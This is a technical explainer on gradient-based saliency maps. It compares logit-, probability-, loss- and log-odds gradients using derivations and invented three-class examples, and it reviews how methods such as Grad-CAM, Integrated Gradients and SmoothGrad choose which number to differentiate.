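# Logit-gradients and loss-gradients in saliency maps: what each measures and how they differ

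## What is a saliency map, and which number does it differentiate?

A saliency map is a picture or list that scores each feature of an input by its importance to a model's output. For an image classifier, which sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes, the features are pixels and the map is an image of the same size, with the pixels that mattered shown bright and the rest dark. For a language model, the features are words or word fragments. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan. A doctor who can see which part of the scan produced the recommendation can judge it better. The terms "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" mean much the same thing as "saliency map".

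Many saliency methods use a derivative. They take one number that the model computes, calculate how much a small change in each feature would change it, and colour the features accordingly. For a classifier, two common choices are the raw score that the network gives a class and the loss, which measures how badly the network did on that class. The choice between them can change the map.

### From the input to the loss

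A classifier takes an input x, a list of D numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The classifier passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which combines them using weights, which are numbers learned during training. The last layer produces one number per class, called the **logit** and written f_i for class i. A logit can be any real number, and the model predicts the class with the largest logit.

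Logits are awkward to read, so a function called the **softmax** turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / sum over j of exp(f_j)

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the results add up to 1. Training then needs a measure of error, and for classifiers this is usually the **cross-entropy loss**. In its general form, which Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, write out, the loss is minus the sum over all classes of the target probability times the logarithm of the model's probability. When exactly one class counts as right, its target is 1 and all the others are 0, so a single term survives:

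l_i = -log p_i

The loss is 0 if the model gives class i a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. An invented classifier with three classes shows the whole path:

| Class | Logit f_i | exp(f_i) | Probability p_i | Loss l_i if this class is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| fox | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

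The cat's probability depends on all three logits. If the dog's logit rises from 1 to 5, the cat's probability drops from 0.665 to about 0.047, even though the cat's logit stays the same.

A gradient is a list of partial derivatives. For any number h that depends on the input, its gradient with respect to the input, or **input-gradient**, is

grad h = (∂h/∂x_1, ..., ∂h/∂x_D)

with one entry per feature. If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, then raising that pixel by 0.01 raises h by about 0.005. The approximation holds only for small changes.

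Readers who have met gradients in machine learning have probably met the one used in training. The optimiser holds the examples fixed, differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A saliency map is computed by holding the trained weights fixed and differentiating with respect to the input, so its gradient has one entry per pixel rather than one per weight. More importantly here, someone making a saliency map can differentiate any number the network produces, whereas training has to differentiate the loss because its purpose is to reduce the loss.

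### Drawing the map

The standard way to compute a saliency map for a deep image classifier comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They motivate it with a linear model, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the entries of the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The bright pixels in the map are therefore those that need to change least to affect the score most.

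In practice the recipe has five steps.

1. Run the trained network forward on the input and store the intermediate values.
2. Choose one number at the output. A derivative of the full list of logits would be a table with a row for every class, so one has to settle on a class and on a stage of the computation. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score before the softmax and drew their published maps for the top predicted class.
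3. Run backward from that number. The backpropagation algorithm applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, and one pass delivers all D derivatives.
4. Reduce the result to one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channels.
5. Turn the values into brightness or colour.

Logit and loss maps differ at step 2, but steps 4 and 5 also affect how the map looks. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so a pixel whose brightening would help the class looks the same as one whose brightening would hurt it. Whether that direction is useful depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that handwritten digits in the MNIST collection are always white, so a positive derivative there indicates evidence for the digit. On ImageNet, a large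 collection of photographs, they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one are both balls, but their derivatives have opposite signs. They also found that a few pixels often have derivatives far above the rest, and that without a cap at around the 99th percentile the map may come out almost entirely black. Because plotting choices alone can make two maps look different, anyone comparing a logit map with a loss map should plot both in the same way.

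The gradient is also a narrower measure than "importance" suggests. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that partial derivatives show which changes would make an image more or less car-like, not what in the image indicates a car. The two can differ greatly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the variable is responsible for the entire output.

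Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix this. The method averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values, so that the attributions add up to the change in the output. Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to reduce the speckle in plain gradient maps. It makes about 50 copies of the input, adds random noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range to each, and averages the resulting maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which usually stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids that respond to different visual patterns. It weights each grid by the averaged gradient of a class score, adds the grids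 up, and keeps only the positive part, which gives a blurry heatmap of the regions that favour the class.

Newer methods have not replaced these. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes an attribution method based on game theory, still compares its method with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. With all of these gradient methods, someone still has to choose the number in step 2, because averaging gradients or stopping them early does not determine which number is differentiated.

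There is no known correct saliency map to compare against, so researchers often evaluate maps with a **perturbation test**. Samek and colleagues developed a general procedure for this, which removes or scrambles features in the order the map ranks them and records how the model's output changes. If the map is good, starting with the top-ranked pixels should make the output fall steeply. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust the result because the score may fall only because a scrambled photograph is unlike anything in the training data. The experimenter must also choose whether to measure a logit, a probability or some other output, much like choosing which number to differentiate when making the map.

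### Three gradients of one prediction

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) names two kinds of input-gradient, and a third should be included with them.

- The **logit-gradient**, grad f_i, measures how a small change in each feature would change the raw score of class i.
- The **loss-gradient**, grad l_i, measures how the same change would alter the cross-entropy loss with class i as the label. In this setting the term always refers to derivatives with respect to the input, never the weights.
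- The **probability-gradient**, grad p_i, measures how the change would alter the softmax probability of class i.

Of the three gradients, the probability-gradient has been used the longest to explain single classifications. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an explanation for a two-class model as the gradient of the positive class's probability. They interpreted the sign of each entry as the direction the probability would move if that feature were raised, and the size of the entry as how much it would move.

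Writers can easily switch between these quantities without noticing. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* introduces the plain gradient method as a gradient of the loss function, then gives a recipe that differentiates the class score, and elsewhere interprets such gradients as changes in the predicted probability, but it treats all three as one map. Recent work on language models tends to be more explicit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists the score (such as a logit, probability, loss or log-likelihood) as the first of five things that an attribution claim should specify. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares several attribution methods and starts them all from the same output number, so that differences between methods cannot come from explaining different numbers.

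All three gradients require a choice of class, but the choice is easier to overlook with the loss. The training label is the true class, and code that reuses the training loss often reuses that label too. Someone explaining a prediction may not have the true label, or may want to know about the predicted class instead. The two labels are the same when the model is right, but suppose the photograph in the table shows a dog. With the predicted class as the label, the loss is 0.41, and its gradient concerns the mistaken prediction of "cat". With the true class as the label, the loss is 1.41, and its gradient concerns what would move the model towards or away from "dog". Both maps are legitimate, but a caption that reads only "gradient of the loss" does not distinguish them. Lerma and Lucas avoid the problem in part of their analysis by considering only inputs that the model classifies correctly.

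The loss also has its sign reversed, since a high logit or probability favours a class and a high loss counts against it. If raising a feature makes class i more probable, the feature's entry is positive in the probability-gradient and negative in the loss-gradient. Many authors flip the sign and differentiate log p_i, which gives the same map with the colours exchanged. The sign can also be reversed without using a loss. For problems with many classes, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry in their explanation marks a feature whose increase would make that class less probable.

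The gradient's sign doesn't affect a map of absolute values, but it matters a lot for a signed map. It matters even more for Grad-CAM, which discards negative values at its final step. Applying Grad-CAM to the loss without flipping the sign would keep the regions that count against the class and delete the ones that support it.

Researchers commonly treat both logit-gradients and loss-gradients as showing which features matter to the model's prediction. A difference in sign between the two is easy to correct, but even for the same model, input and class, one can highlight a feature to which the other gives almost no weight.

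## Which saliency methods use logit-gradients and which use loss-gradients?

Most gradient-based saliency methods differentiate the logit, and a smaller group differentiates the probability. Loss-gradients came into saliency research mainly through work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Researchers give different reasons for these choices, some of which have little to do with explaining a prediction.

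### Probabilities and logits in the early methods

Baehrens and colleagues used the probability because they started from an ideal classifier, the Bayes classifier, which picks the class with the highest true probability at each point. They therefore took an explanation to be the direction in which that probability changes fastest. But real classifiers don't always output probabilities. A support vector machine, a standard method before deep networks, outputs a score whose sign decides between two classes, and the gradient of that score can point in the wrong direction.

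Their example has a single feature and two clusters of data, one for each class. The machine builds its score from bumps centred on training points, so the score is high over the positive cluster and falls towards zero on the side away from the negative class. If a point on that side moves further from the negative class, its score falls, which suggests that the positive class has become less likely, even though the probability of that class keeps rising.

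To get a probability from such a classifier, Baehrens and colleagues built a second model that approximates it. They labelled data points with the original classifier's predictions, estimated the density of each class around a point, and divided one class's density by the total. This gave them a smooth probability that they could differentiate. The method works even for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no useful gradient because it decides by a vote among the closest training examples. On a data set of iris flowers, the second model's gradients showed that smaller petals distinguish one species from *Iris versicolor* and larger petals distinguish another.

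This is a good argument for estimating probabilities from densities, but it doesn't show that converting a score into a probability helps. Baehrens and colleagues mention Platt's older method, which passes the machine's score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Because the curve always rises with the score, the probability's gradient points in the same direction as the score's gradient, even when that direction is wrong.

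Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit, and they explained why in a part of their paper that is not about saliency maps. They were generating images from scratch to show what a network had learned about a class. Starting from a blank image, they adjusted the pixels to make

f_i(x) − λ‖x‖²

as large as possible, where the second term keeps the pixel values from growing too large. Had they maximised the probability, the optimiser could have succeeded by lowering the logits of the other classes. They wanted a picture of one class alone, so they used its logit. They also tried the probability and found the resulting images less visually prominent.

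Simonyan and colleagues used the same score for saliency maps without arguing for it separately, and their original reason does not automatically apply. An optimiser that starts from a blank image can change every pixel a great deal, and may do so largely to suppress rival classes, whereas a saliency map describes small changes to an actual photograph. Someone who asks why a network chose "cat" over "dog" may also want to see the pixels that count against "dog". Simonyan and colleagues cited the work of Baehrens and colleagues as a similar technique but did not mention that the two methods differentiate different quantities.

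### Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients

Lerma and Lucas compared the scores that several later methods use. Grad-CAM differentiates the logit, although they found implementations that differentiate the probability instead. They can see the sense in that, since training compares probabilities with targets, but they warn that probability-gradients tend to vanish when the model is nearly certain. Grad-CAM++, a 2018 variant, first applies an exponential to the logit. By the chain rule,

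grad exp(f_i) = exp(f_i) · grad f_i

so the exponential multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same positive number. In a plain gradient map, that would change the overall brightness and leave the pattern alone. Grad-CAM++ does more with the gradients than plot them, but Lerma and Lucas had shown in earlier work that it is practically equivalent to a version of Grad-CAM that uses only the positive gradients.

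Integrated Gradients normally differentiates the probability, and Lerma and Lucas argue that it must. The method's designers required that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. Two networks can have the same probabilities for every input but different logits, so attributions computed from the logits can violate this requirement. Their argument depends on treating the probabilities as the network's output. A user who treats the logits as the output can differentiate them and still satisfy the requirement.

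Lerma and Lucas therefore ask whether the logits or the probabilities are the intended output. They argue that if the logits were the real output and the probabilities just a readable version of them, training ought to compare the logits with target logits, and they know of no common loss function that does so. Even "softmax cross entropy with logits" applies a softmax internally and then compares probabilities. They conclude that the probability is usually the better choice, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. Their variant, RSI Grad-CAM, uses the probability but collects gradients at a series of inputs between a baseline and the image, so it can still pick up a signal when the gradient at the image is close to zero.

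The training argument is somewhat persuasive, since training optimizes only the network's probabilities. But the choice also depends on what a person wants to explain, and someone studying how a network accumulates evidence for one class may have good reason to look at the logit.

### Why adversarial research used the loss

An attacker trying to fool a classifier looks for a small change to the input that increases the loss as much as possible. The loss-gradient gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Projected gradient descent, a common attack, repeatedly steps in that direction and moves the image back whenever it is more than a fixed distance from the original. In adversarial training, the network then learns to classify the altered images correctly.

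Researchers in this field thus already had loss-gradients before they thought of them as explanations. When they plotted them, several groups noticed that the pictures looked clearer for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, list Ross and Doshi-Velez among these groups. Ross and Doshi-Velez also trained networks with a penalty on the size of the loss's input-gradient. This penalty directly defends against small attacks, because a slight change to the pixels cannot raise the loss by much where that gradient is small. A penalty on one logit's gradient would not give this protection, because an attack can also succeed by raising another class's logit.

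Kim and colleagues also preferred the loss because its gradient is generally perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. With two classes, the loss depends only on the difference between the two logits, and the boundary is the set of inputs where that difference is zero. The loss is therefore constant along the boundary, and a function's gradient is always perpendicular to a surface on which the function stays constant. The gradient of a single logit need not be perpendicular to the boundary. Away from the boundary, or with more than two classes, the loss-gradient is only approximately perpendicular to it.

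They used this property to explain why adversarial training makes the maps clearer. They conjectured that an ordinary network's boundary is tilted along directions in which real images hardly vary, so a step perpendicular to the boundary leads away from realistic images. Adversarial training, on this account, removes the tilt, so the gradient points towards realistic images of the other class. They tested this on a two-dimensional toy data set and left a fuller test to later work.

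Kim and colleagues also expected most observations about loss-gradients to hold for logit-gradients, because the loss-gradient is a weighted combination of all the logit-gradients. But a combination of a thousand gradients need not resemble any one of them. By 2019, many researchers had measured how well logit-gradients explain a network, but Kim and colleagues knew of no one who had done so for loss-gradients.

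### Textbook and software

By then the two kinds of gradient had become easy to confuse. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* switches between loss, class score and probability, and wrongly says that Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the loss. The chapter's recipe is closer to their paper, because it sets all the other classes to zero and starts the backward pass from one class. A backward pass from the cross-entropy loss would start from every logit.

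The chapter's reading of a positive gradient as a rise in the class's probability is more likely to mislead. It is right for a probability-gradient, but it can be wrong for a logit-gradient. Take the invented classifier with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, and suppose it has two features:

| | Effect on the logits, per unit | Cat's logit-gradient | Cat's probability-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
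| Feature A | cat +1, dog +5 | 1 | −0.59 |
| Feature B | cat +1 | 1 | 0.22 |

Raising feature A by 0.1 lifts the cat's logit from 2 to 2.1, but the dog's logit rises faster, so the cat's probability drops from 0.665 to 0.598. A logit map gives features A and B equal weight. In a probability map of absolute values, A is more than two and a half times as bright as B, even though raising A makes "cat" less likely.

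The same saliency code can produce different gradients depending on what the model outputs. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, has a saliency function that differentiates whatever the user's model returns for the chosen class. If the model stops at the logits, the result is a logit-gradient, and if it ends in a softmax, the result is a probability-gradient. To get a loss-gradient, a user can pass in a function that returns the loss. The example in Captum's documentation uses a classifier that returns probabilities, although the paper it cites for the method, by Simonyan and colleagues, deliberately avoided the probability. Captum also takes absolute values by default, so the map would not show that feature A works against the cat.

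According to the *Saliency Maps* page of its documentation, Xplique, another toolbox, differentiates the model's last layer by default, but its developers recommend using the layer before the softmax. The page gives no reason for this recommendation. If a model ends in a softmax, the default therefore produces the map that the developers advise against. Users can check which map they have by looking at the model's raw outputs for a few inputs. If the outputs are never negative and always add up to 1, the model almost certainly ends in a softmax.

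### Choices in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether to use the gradient of the logit or of the loss, though they justify their choice more often in recent papers. In a language model, the classes are the tokens (words or word fragments) that could come next, and each token has its own logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vector that the model uses to compute one token's logit and carries it backward through a simplified, linear version of the network. This scores every input token and internal component in a single backward pass.

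They stop at the logit for two reasons. The rule they would need for the softmax relies on its derivatives, which vanish when the model is very confident of the next token. Any error made at the softmax would also spread through the whole network, because no linear connection bypasses it.

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that a method based only on the right token's logit gives no credit to a component that makes that token more probable by lowering a competitor's logit. They ran into this problem on a task where the model must finish a sentence with the correct one of two names. Starting from a disabled network, they restored components in ranked order, and the probability of the correct name climbed above 140 per cent of its normal level, then fell as they restored opposing components. They attribute the fall partly to having ranked components by their effect on the logit. Their test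 measures probability, which also depends on competitors' logits, and their method leaves those out by design. One remedy they suggest is to start from a difference between logits, which would include the competitor without going through the softmax.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, take the gradient of the probability. Their method changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows so that large structures in the image appear before fine details. They use the probability because the original Integrated Gradients did, and they add that saturated logits give vanishingly small or unstable gradients. They also tried the logit, which did worse on a perturbation test that tracks the model's confidence.

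Their second reason seems to contradict Jantsch and colleagues, who avoid the probability because its gradients vanish. Where each method takes its gradients explains part of the conflict. A method that uses only the actual input gets very small gradients if the probability has flattened out there. A path method also takes gradients at intermediate images, where the model's confidence is often still low. But this explains only why the probability is usable on a path. The claim that logits saturate needs separate support, because a logit has no upper limit and the flattening at high confidence comes from the softmax.

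Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) also use loss-gradients in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They study how to stop saliency maps from changing drastically when someone makes a tiny change to the input. A map changes quickly where the differentiated function curves sharply, so they want functions with little curvature. Existing theory describes how the learning rate affects the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. They extend it to curvature with respect to the input and argue that, under certain assumptions, a larger learning rate gives more stable maps. Because the theory is about the loss, they differentiate the negative log-probability, which is the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class. They acknowledge that logit-gradients are more common in work on explanation, and they do not claim that the loss explains a prediction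 better.

| Method | Year | Number differentiated | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation vectors (Baehrens and colleagues) | 2009 | Probability | It follows from the ideal classifier; a raw score can point the wrong way far from the data |
| Class saliency maps (Simonyan and colleagues) | 2013 | Logit | A probability can rise because rival classes fall (an argument about generated images) |
| Grad-CAM | 2016 | Logit | Probability-gradients vanish near certainty, according to Lerma and Lucas |
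| Integrated Gradients | 2017 | Probability | Networks with equal predictions should get equal attributions, according to Lerma and Lucas |
| Grad-CAM++ | 2018 | Exponential of the logit | Lerma and Lucas report the choice without a reason |
| Loss-gradients of adversarially trained networks (Kim and colleagues, 2019) | 2019 | Loss | The gradient is generally perpendicular to the decision boundary |
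| RSI Grad-CAM (Lerma and Lucas) | 2022 | Probability | Gradients along a path are less likely to vanish |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation (Jantsch and colleagues) | 2026 | Logit | The softmax's derivatives vanish near certainty, and errors made there spread |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 2026 | Probability | It follows the original method and gives more stable results along a path |
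| Gradient maps in a study of robustness (Mehrpanah and colleagues) | 2026 | Loss | It matches the theory of how networks train |

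## How is the loss-gradient built from the logit-gradients?

The loss-gradient of a class is a weighted sum of all the classes' logit-gradients, with weights that depend on the model's probabilities. The weight on the class's own logit-gradient has the opposite sign from the weights on the others. A loss map therefore shows what separates the class from the other classes, while a logit map shows what raises the class's own score.

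### The derivation

Substituting the softmax formula into l_i = -log p_i splits the loss into two parts:

l_i = log(sum over j of exp(f_j)) - f_i

The first part is the **log-sum-exp**, or LSE, and it is the same whichever class is the label. By the chain rule, its gradient is

grad LSE = (sum over j of exp(f_j) · grad f_j) / (sum over j of exp(f_j))

Each exp(f_j) divided by the whole sum is the softmax probability p_j, so the gradient of the LSE is the average of all the logit-gradients, weighted by probability. Subtracting grad f_i gives the loss-gradient:

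grad l_i = -grad f_i + sum over j of p_j · grad f_j

Lerma and Lucas reach the same result in a different way. They show that the derivative of the loss with respect to any logit is the model's probability for that class minus the target. If the label is "cat" and the model gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the three derivatives are -0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. The derivatives always add up to zero. The backward pass starts from these numbers, so a loss map takes one backward pass, like a logit map, even with a thousand classes.

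The sum over j includes class i itself, which makes the comparison between classes hard to see. Collecting the two terms that contain grad f_i leaves -(1 - p_i) · grad f_i, and taking 1 - p_i outside a bracket gives

grad l_i = -(1 - p_i) · [grad f_i - sum over j ≠ i of (p_j / (1 - p_i)) · grad f_j]

The factor in front of the bracket, 1 - p_i, is the total probability the model assigns to the competitors of class i, so their weights p_j / (1 - p_i) add up to 1. The bracket, which we call the **contrast**, is therefore the logit-gradient of class i minus a probability-weighted average of its competitors' logit-gradients.

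*ECSEL* (2026), which proposes a classifier that learns an explicit equation for each class, states that a feature raises a class's probability only if its gradient for that class exceeds the probability-weighted average over all classes. Its gradients measure the effect of a proportional change in a feature, such as a rise of one per cent, but the same condition holds for ordinary gradients.

### Three pixels, three classes

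Suppose the invented classifier with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox has just three input pixels, A, B and C. Increasing A raises all three logits equally, increasing B raises only the cat logit, and increasing C raises only the dog logit.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's logit-gradient | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog's logit-gradient | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fox's logit-gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 |
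| Average of the three, weighted by probability | 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| Cat's logit-gradient minus the average (minus the loss-gradient) | 0 | 0.335 | -0.245 |

In the cat's logit map, A is the brightest pixel and C is black. When the sign of the loss map is flipped so that positive entries favour the cat, A is zero, B has the highest value, and C counts against the cat.

Small changes to the pixels confirm the loss map. Increasing A by 0.1 raises the logits to 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3, but the probabilities stay the same because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Increasing C by 0.1 raises only the dog's logit, to 1.1. The cat's probability drops from 0.665 to 0.649 and its loss rises by about 0.025, which matches the gradient.

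If the cat's logit is 12 instead of 2 and everything else stays the same, the dog still has 73 per cent of the competitors' probability and the fox 27 per cent, so the contrast is still (0, 1, -0.731). But the competitors' total probability falls from 0.335 to 0.000023. The logit map is therefore unchanged, while minus the loss-gradient is now about (0, 0.000023, -0.000017), the same pattern as before but about 15,000 times smaller.

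With only two classes, the contrast is one logit-gradient minus the other, so the maps for the two classes are exact opposites. In larger classifiers, the maps for two classes are nearly opposite if those classes have most of the probability. Wang and Wang proposed the contrast as an explanation method in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They used a network that classifies 200 bird species and picked photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The contrast maps for the top two species were almost complementary, whereas the ordinary logit maps looked much alike.

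Eriksson and colleagues also tried subtracting an equally weighted average of all the other classes, and the result was nearly indistinguishable from the plain logit map. With 199 other classes, even a close competitor gets a weight of only about half a per cent. The softmax weights matter because they concentrate the comparison on the few classes that the model might plausibly have predicted instead.

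### Probability and log-odds

The gradients of the probability and the loss differ only in sign and scale. Since p_i = exp(-l_i), the chain rule gives

grad p_i = -p_i · grad l_i

Equation 18 in Lerma and Lucas has a misprint. It sets the probability's gradient equal to minus the gradient of exp(l_i), but the right-hand side should be plus the gradient of exp(-l_i). The misprint does not affect their argument, because they derive the correct relation just before it.

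The Grad-CAM++ paper gives an equivalent formula for the gradient of a class's softmax score with respect to a network's feature maps. This gradient equals the class's probability times the difference between its logit-gradient and the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit-gradients.

A third score, the **log-odds**, compares a class's probability with the total probability of everything else. Dividing p_i by 1 - p_i cancels the softmax's denominator, which leaves

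log(p_i / (1 - p_i)) = f_i - log(sum over j ≠ i of exp(f_j))

Its gradient is exactly the contrast, with no factor in front:

grad log-odds = -grad l_i / (1 - p_i)

For a single input, the loss, the probability and the log-odds therefore all give the same map once their signs match and each map is rescaled to its own maximum. This is true of plain gradient maps, Grad-CAM, and any other method in which doubling the gradient doubles the map. Using the logit instead changes the pattern in the map.

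Lerma and Lucas conclude that the gradient of one class's probability is enough to work out how a pixel affects the loss, but the gradient of one class's logit is not, because the loss depends on all the logits. It is also impossible to recover a logit-gradient from the loss-gradient alone. In the example, pixel A raises every logit by 3 per unit, and its loss-gradient is zero for all three classes. The loss-gradient would still be zero if A raised every logit by 30 per unit.

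The three scores can produce different patterns when a method combines gradients from several inputs, as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad do, because each score weights the inputs differently. For example, a path might run from a black image, where the model gives the class a probability of 0.001, to the photograph, where it gives 0.999. The table shows the number that multiplies the contrast at three points on this path.

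| Point on the path | p_i | Loss: 1 - p_i | Probability: p_i(1 - p_i) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Intermediate image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Actual photograph | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

If the contrast is about equally strong along the whole path, Integrated Gradients on the probability depends mostly on intermediate images where the probability is not close to 0 or 1. On the loss, it also depends heavily on nearly black images, and on the log-odds it depends about equally on all images along the path. Because different pixels may matter at different points on the path, the three maps can highlight different pixels.

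Lerma and Lucas give an example consistent with this account. They drew saliency maps for a VGG19 image classifier using both the probability and its logarithm, whose gradient is the negative of the loss-gradient. The two maps were barely distinguishable with Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at one input, but visibly different with their path-based RSI Grad-CAM. They report no noticeable difference in most of their other preliminary tests, so the effect may be small in practice.

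### Grad-CAM and the boxer

Grad-CAM works with coarse regions instead of pixels, but the same comparison between classes appears there. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that a Grad-CAM map made from the probability is a weighted sum of differences between maps made from the logits. If E_i is the logit-based map for class i, the probability-based map is

p_i · sum over k ≠ i of p_k · (E_i - E_k)

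The proof relies only on the fact that every step of Grad-CAM before the last is linear in the gradients, so a weighted sum of gradients produces the same weighted sum of maps. Replacing grad p_i with its expression in logit-gradients then gives the theorem. One intermediate line of the published proof has the wrong sign, but the final formula is correct.

The theorem applies only before Grad-CAM's last step, the ReLU, which discards negative values. Building the probability-based map from logit-based ones therefore requires subtracting the maps with their negative values intact, then applying the ReLU.

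Cai illustrates the theorem with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The network is ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and the class to explain is "tiger cat". The logit-based Grad-CAM map also highlights the boxer, but the probability-based map does not. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the region around the dog scores 2 in the cat's logit map and 6 in the boxer's, while the region around the cat scores 5 in the cat's map and 1 in the boxer's. Subtracting the boxer's map from the cat's gives -4 for the dog's region and 4 for the cat's, and the ReLU then sets the dog's region to zero.

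Cai considers the highlighted boxer a mistake, because keeping that region could lower the probability of "tiger cat". This objection is weaker if the map is meant to show what raises the cat's logit, since the boxer's region may do that. The subtraction also removes the boxer's region effectively only if "boxer" holds a good share of the competitors' probability. If the model assigned "boxer" almost no probability and split most of it between two breeds of cat, the boxer's map would have almost no weight in the sum, and its region could stay bright.

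The theorem extends to other methods that are linear in the gradients. Cai shows this for HiResCAM, which multiplies each grid by its gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first, and Eriksson and colleagues prove it for a modified XGradCAM. The theorem fails for methods such as LayerCAM that apply a ReLU to the gradients before summing, because this removes part of the evidence against a class. In Cai's examples, LayerCAM highlights the boxer when explaining the cat, even though it uses a score that includes the log-probability.

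### What happens when the model is nearly certain

The factor 1 - p_i does not change the pattern of a single map, and plotting software usually hides it by rescaling the brightness. It matters when someone compares or combines raw values from different maps.

A model might classify two photographs as "cat", one with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.9999. If the contrast is equally strong in both, the loss-gradients are 4,000 times larger for the first photograph. The loss for the second is already close to zero, so small changes to the pixels barely affect the loss. Its small raw gradients therefore don't mean that hardly any pixel mattered. The probability-gradient also shrinks near certainty, but it shrinks when the class is very unlikely too, which makes it a poor choice for comparing explanations of classes that the model rejected.

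The effect is even stronger in averages. Suppose SmoothGrad makes 50 noisy copies of a photograph, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999 on 49 of them but only 0.6 on the last. If the contrasts are equally strong in every copy, the last copy supplies nearly 99 per cent of the total weight in a loss map, compared with 2 per cent in a log-odds map. Uncertain and misclassified examples likewise dominate the result when someone averages loss-gradients over a data set to find out which features matter in general.

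Rounding can also change the pattern. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 as exactly 1. If the cat's logit in the three-pixel example rises to 20, the cat's probability is so close to 1 that p_i - 1 is computed as zero. The tiny probabilities of the dog and the fox stay above zero, because computers store small numbers more finely than numbers near 1. The cat's term therefore drops out of the sum, leaving only the dog's and the fox's terms. Rescaled, the result is (-3, 0, -0.731) instead of (0, 1, -0.731). Pixel A, which has no effect on the prediction, becomes the strongest entry in the map, and pixel B's entry drops to zero.

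Cai gives an example at this level of confidence, in which ResNet-18 assigned a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, a probability above 1 - 10^-15. The probability-based Grad-CAM map failed to highlight the animal, while the logit-based map highlighted it. Cai attributes the failure to vanishing gradients. But smaller gradients alone would not spoil a map that the software rescales to its own maximum, so the more likely causes are rounding or a small constant that plotting code often adds to avoid dividing by zero.

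### Log-odds as a remedy

Differentiating the log-odds removes the factor. It also avoids the rounding problem if the program computes the log-odds directly from the logits, as f_i minus the log-sum-exp of the other classes' logits, because the program then never subtracts a probability from 1.

Cai proposes another remedy, ReST, which adds the logit to the log-probability. When the model is nearly certain, the log-probability's gradient fades but the logit's gradient remains, so the axolotl reappears in the map. However, ReST also brings back what the contrast removes. In the three-pixel example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, its gradient is (3, 1.335, -0.245), which again puts pixel A first. As confidence grows, the ReST map approaches the logit map, so a region like the boxer's could become bright again.

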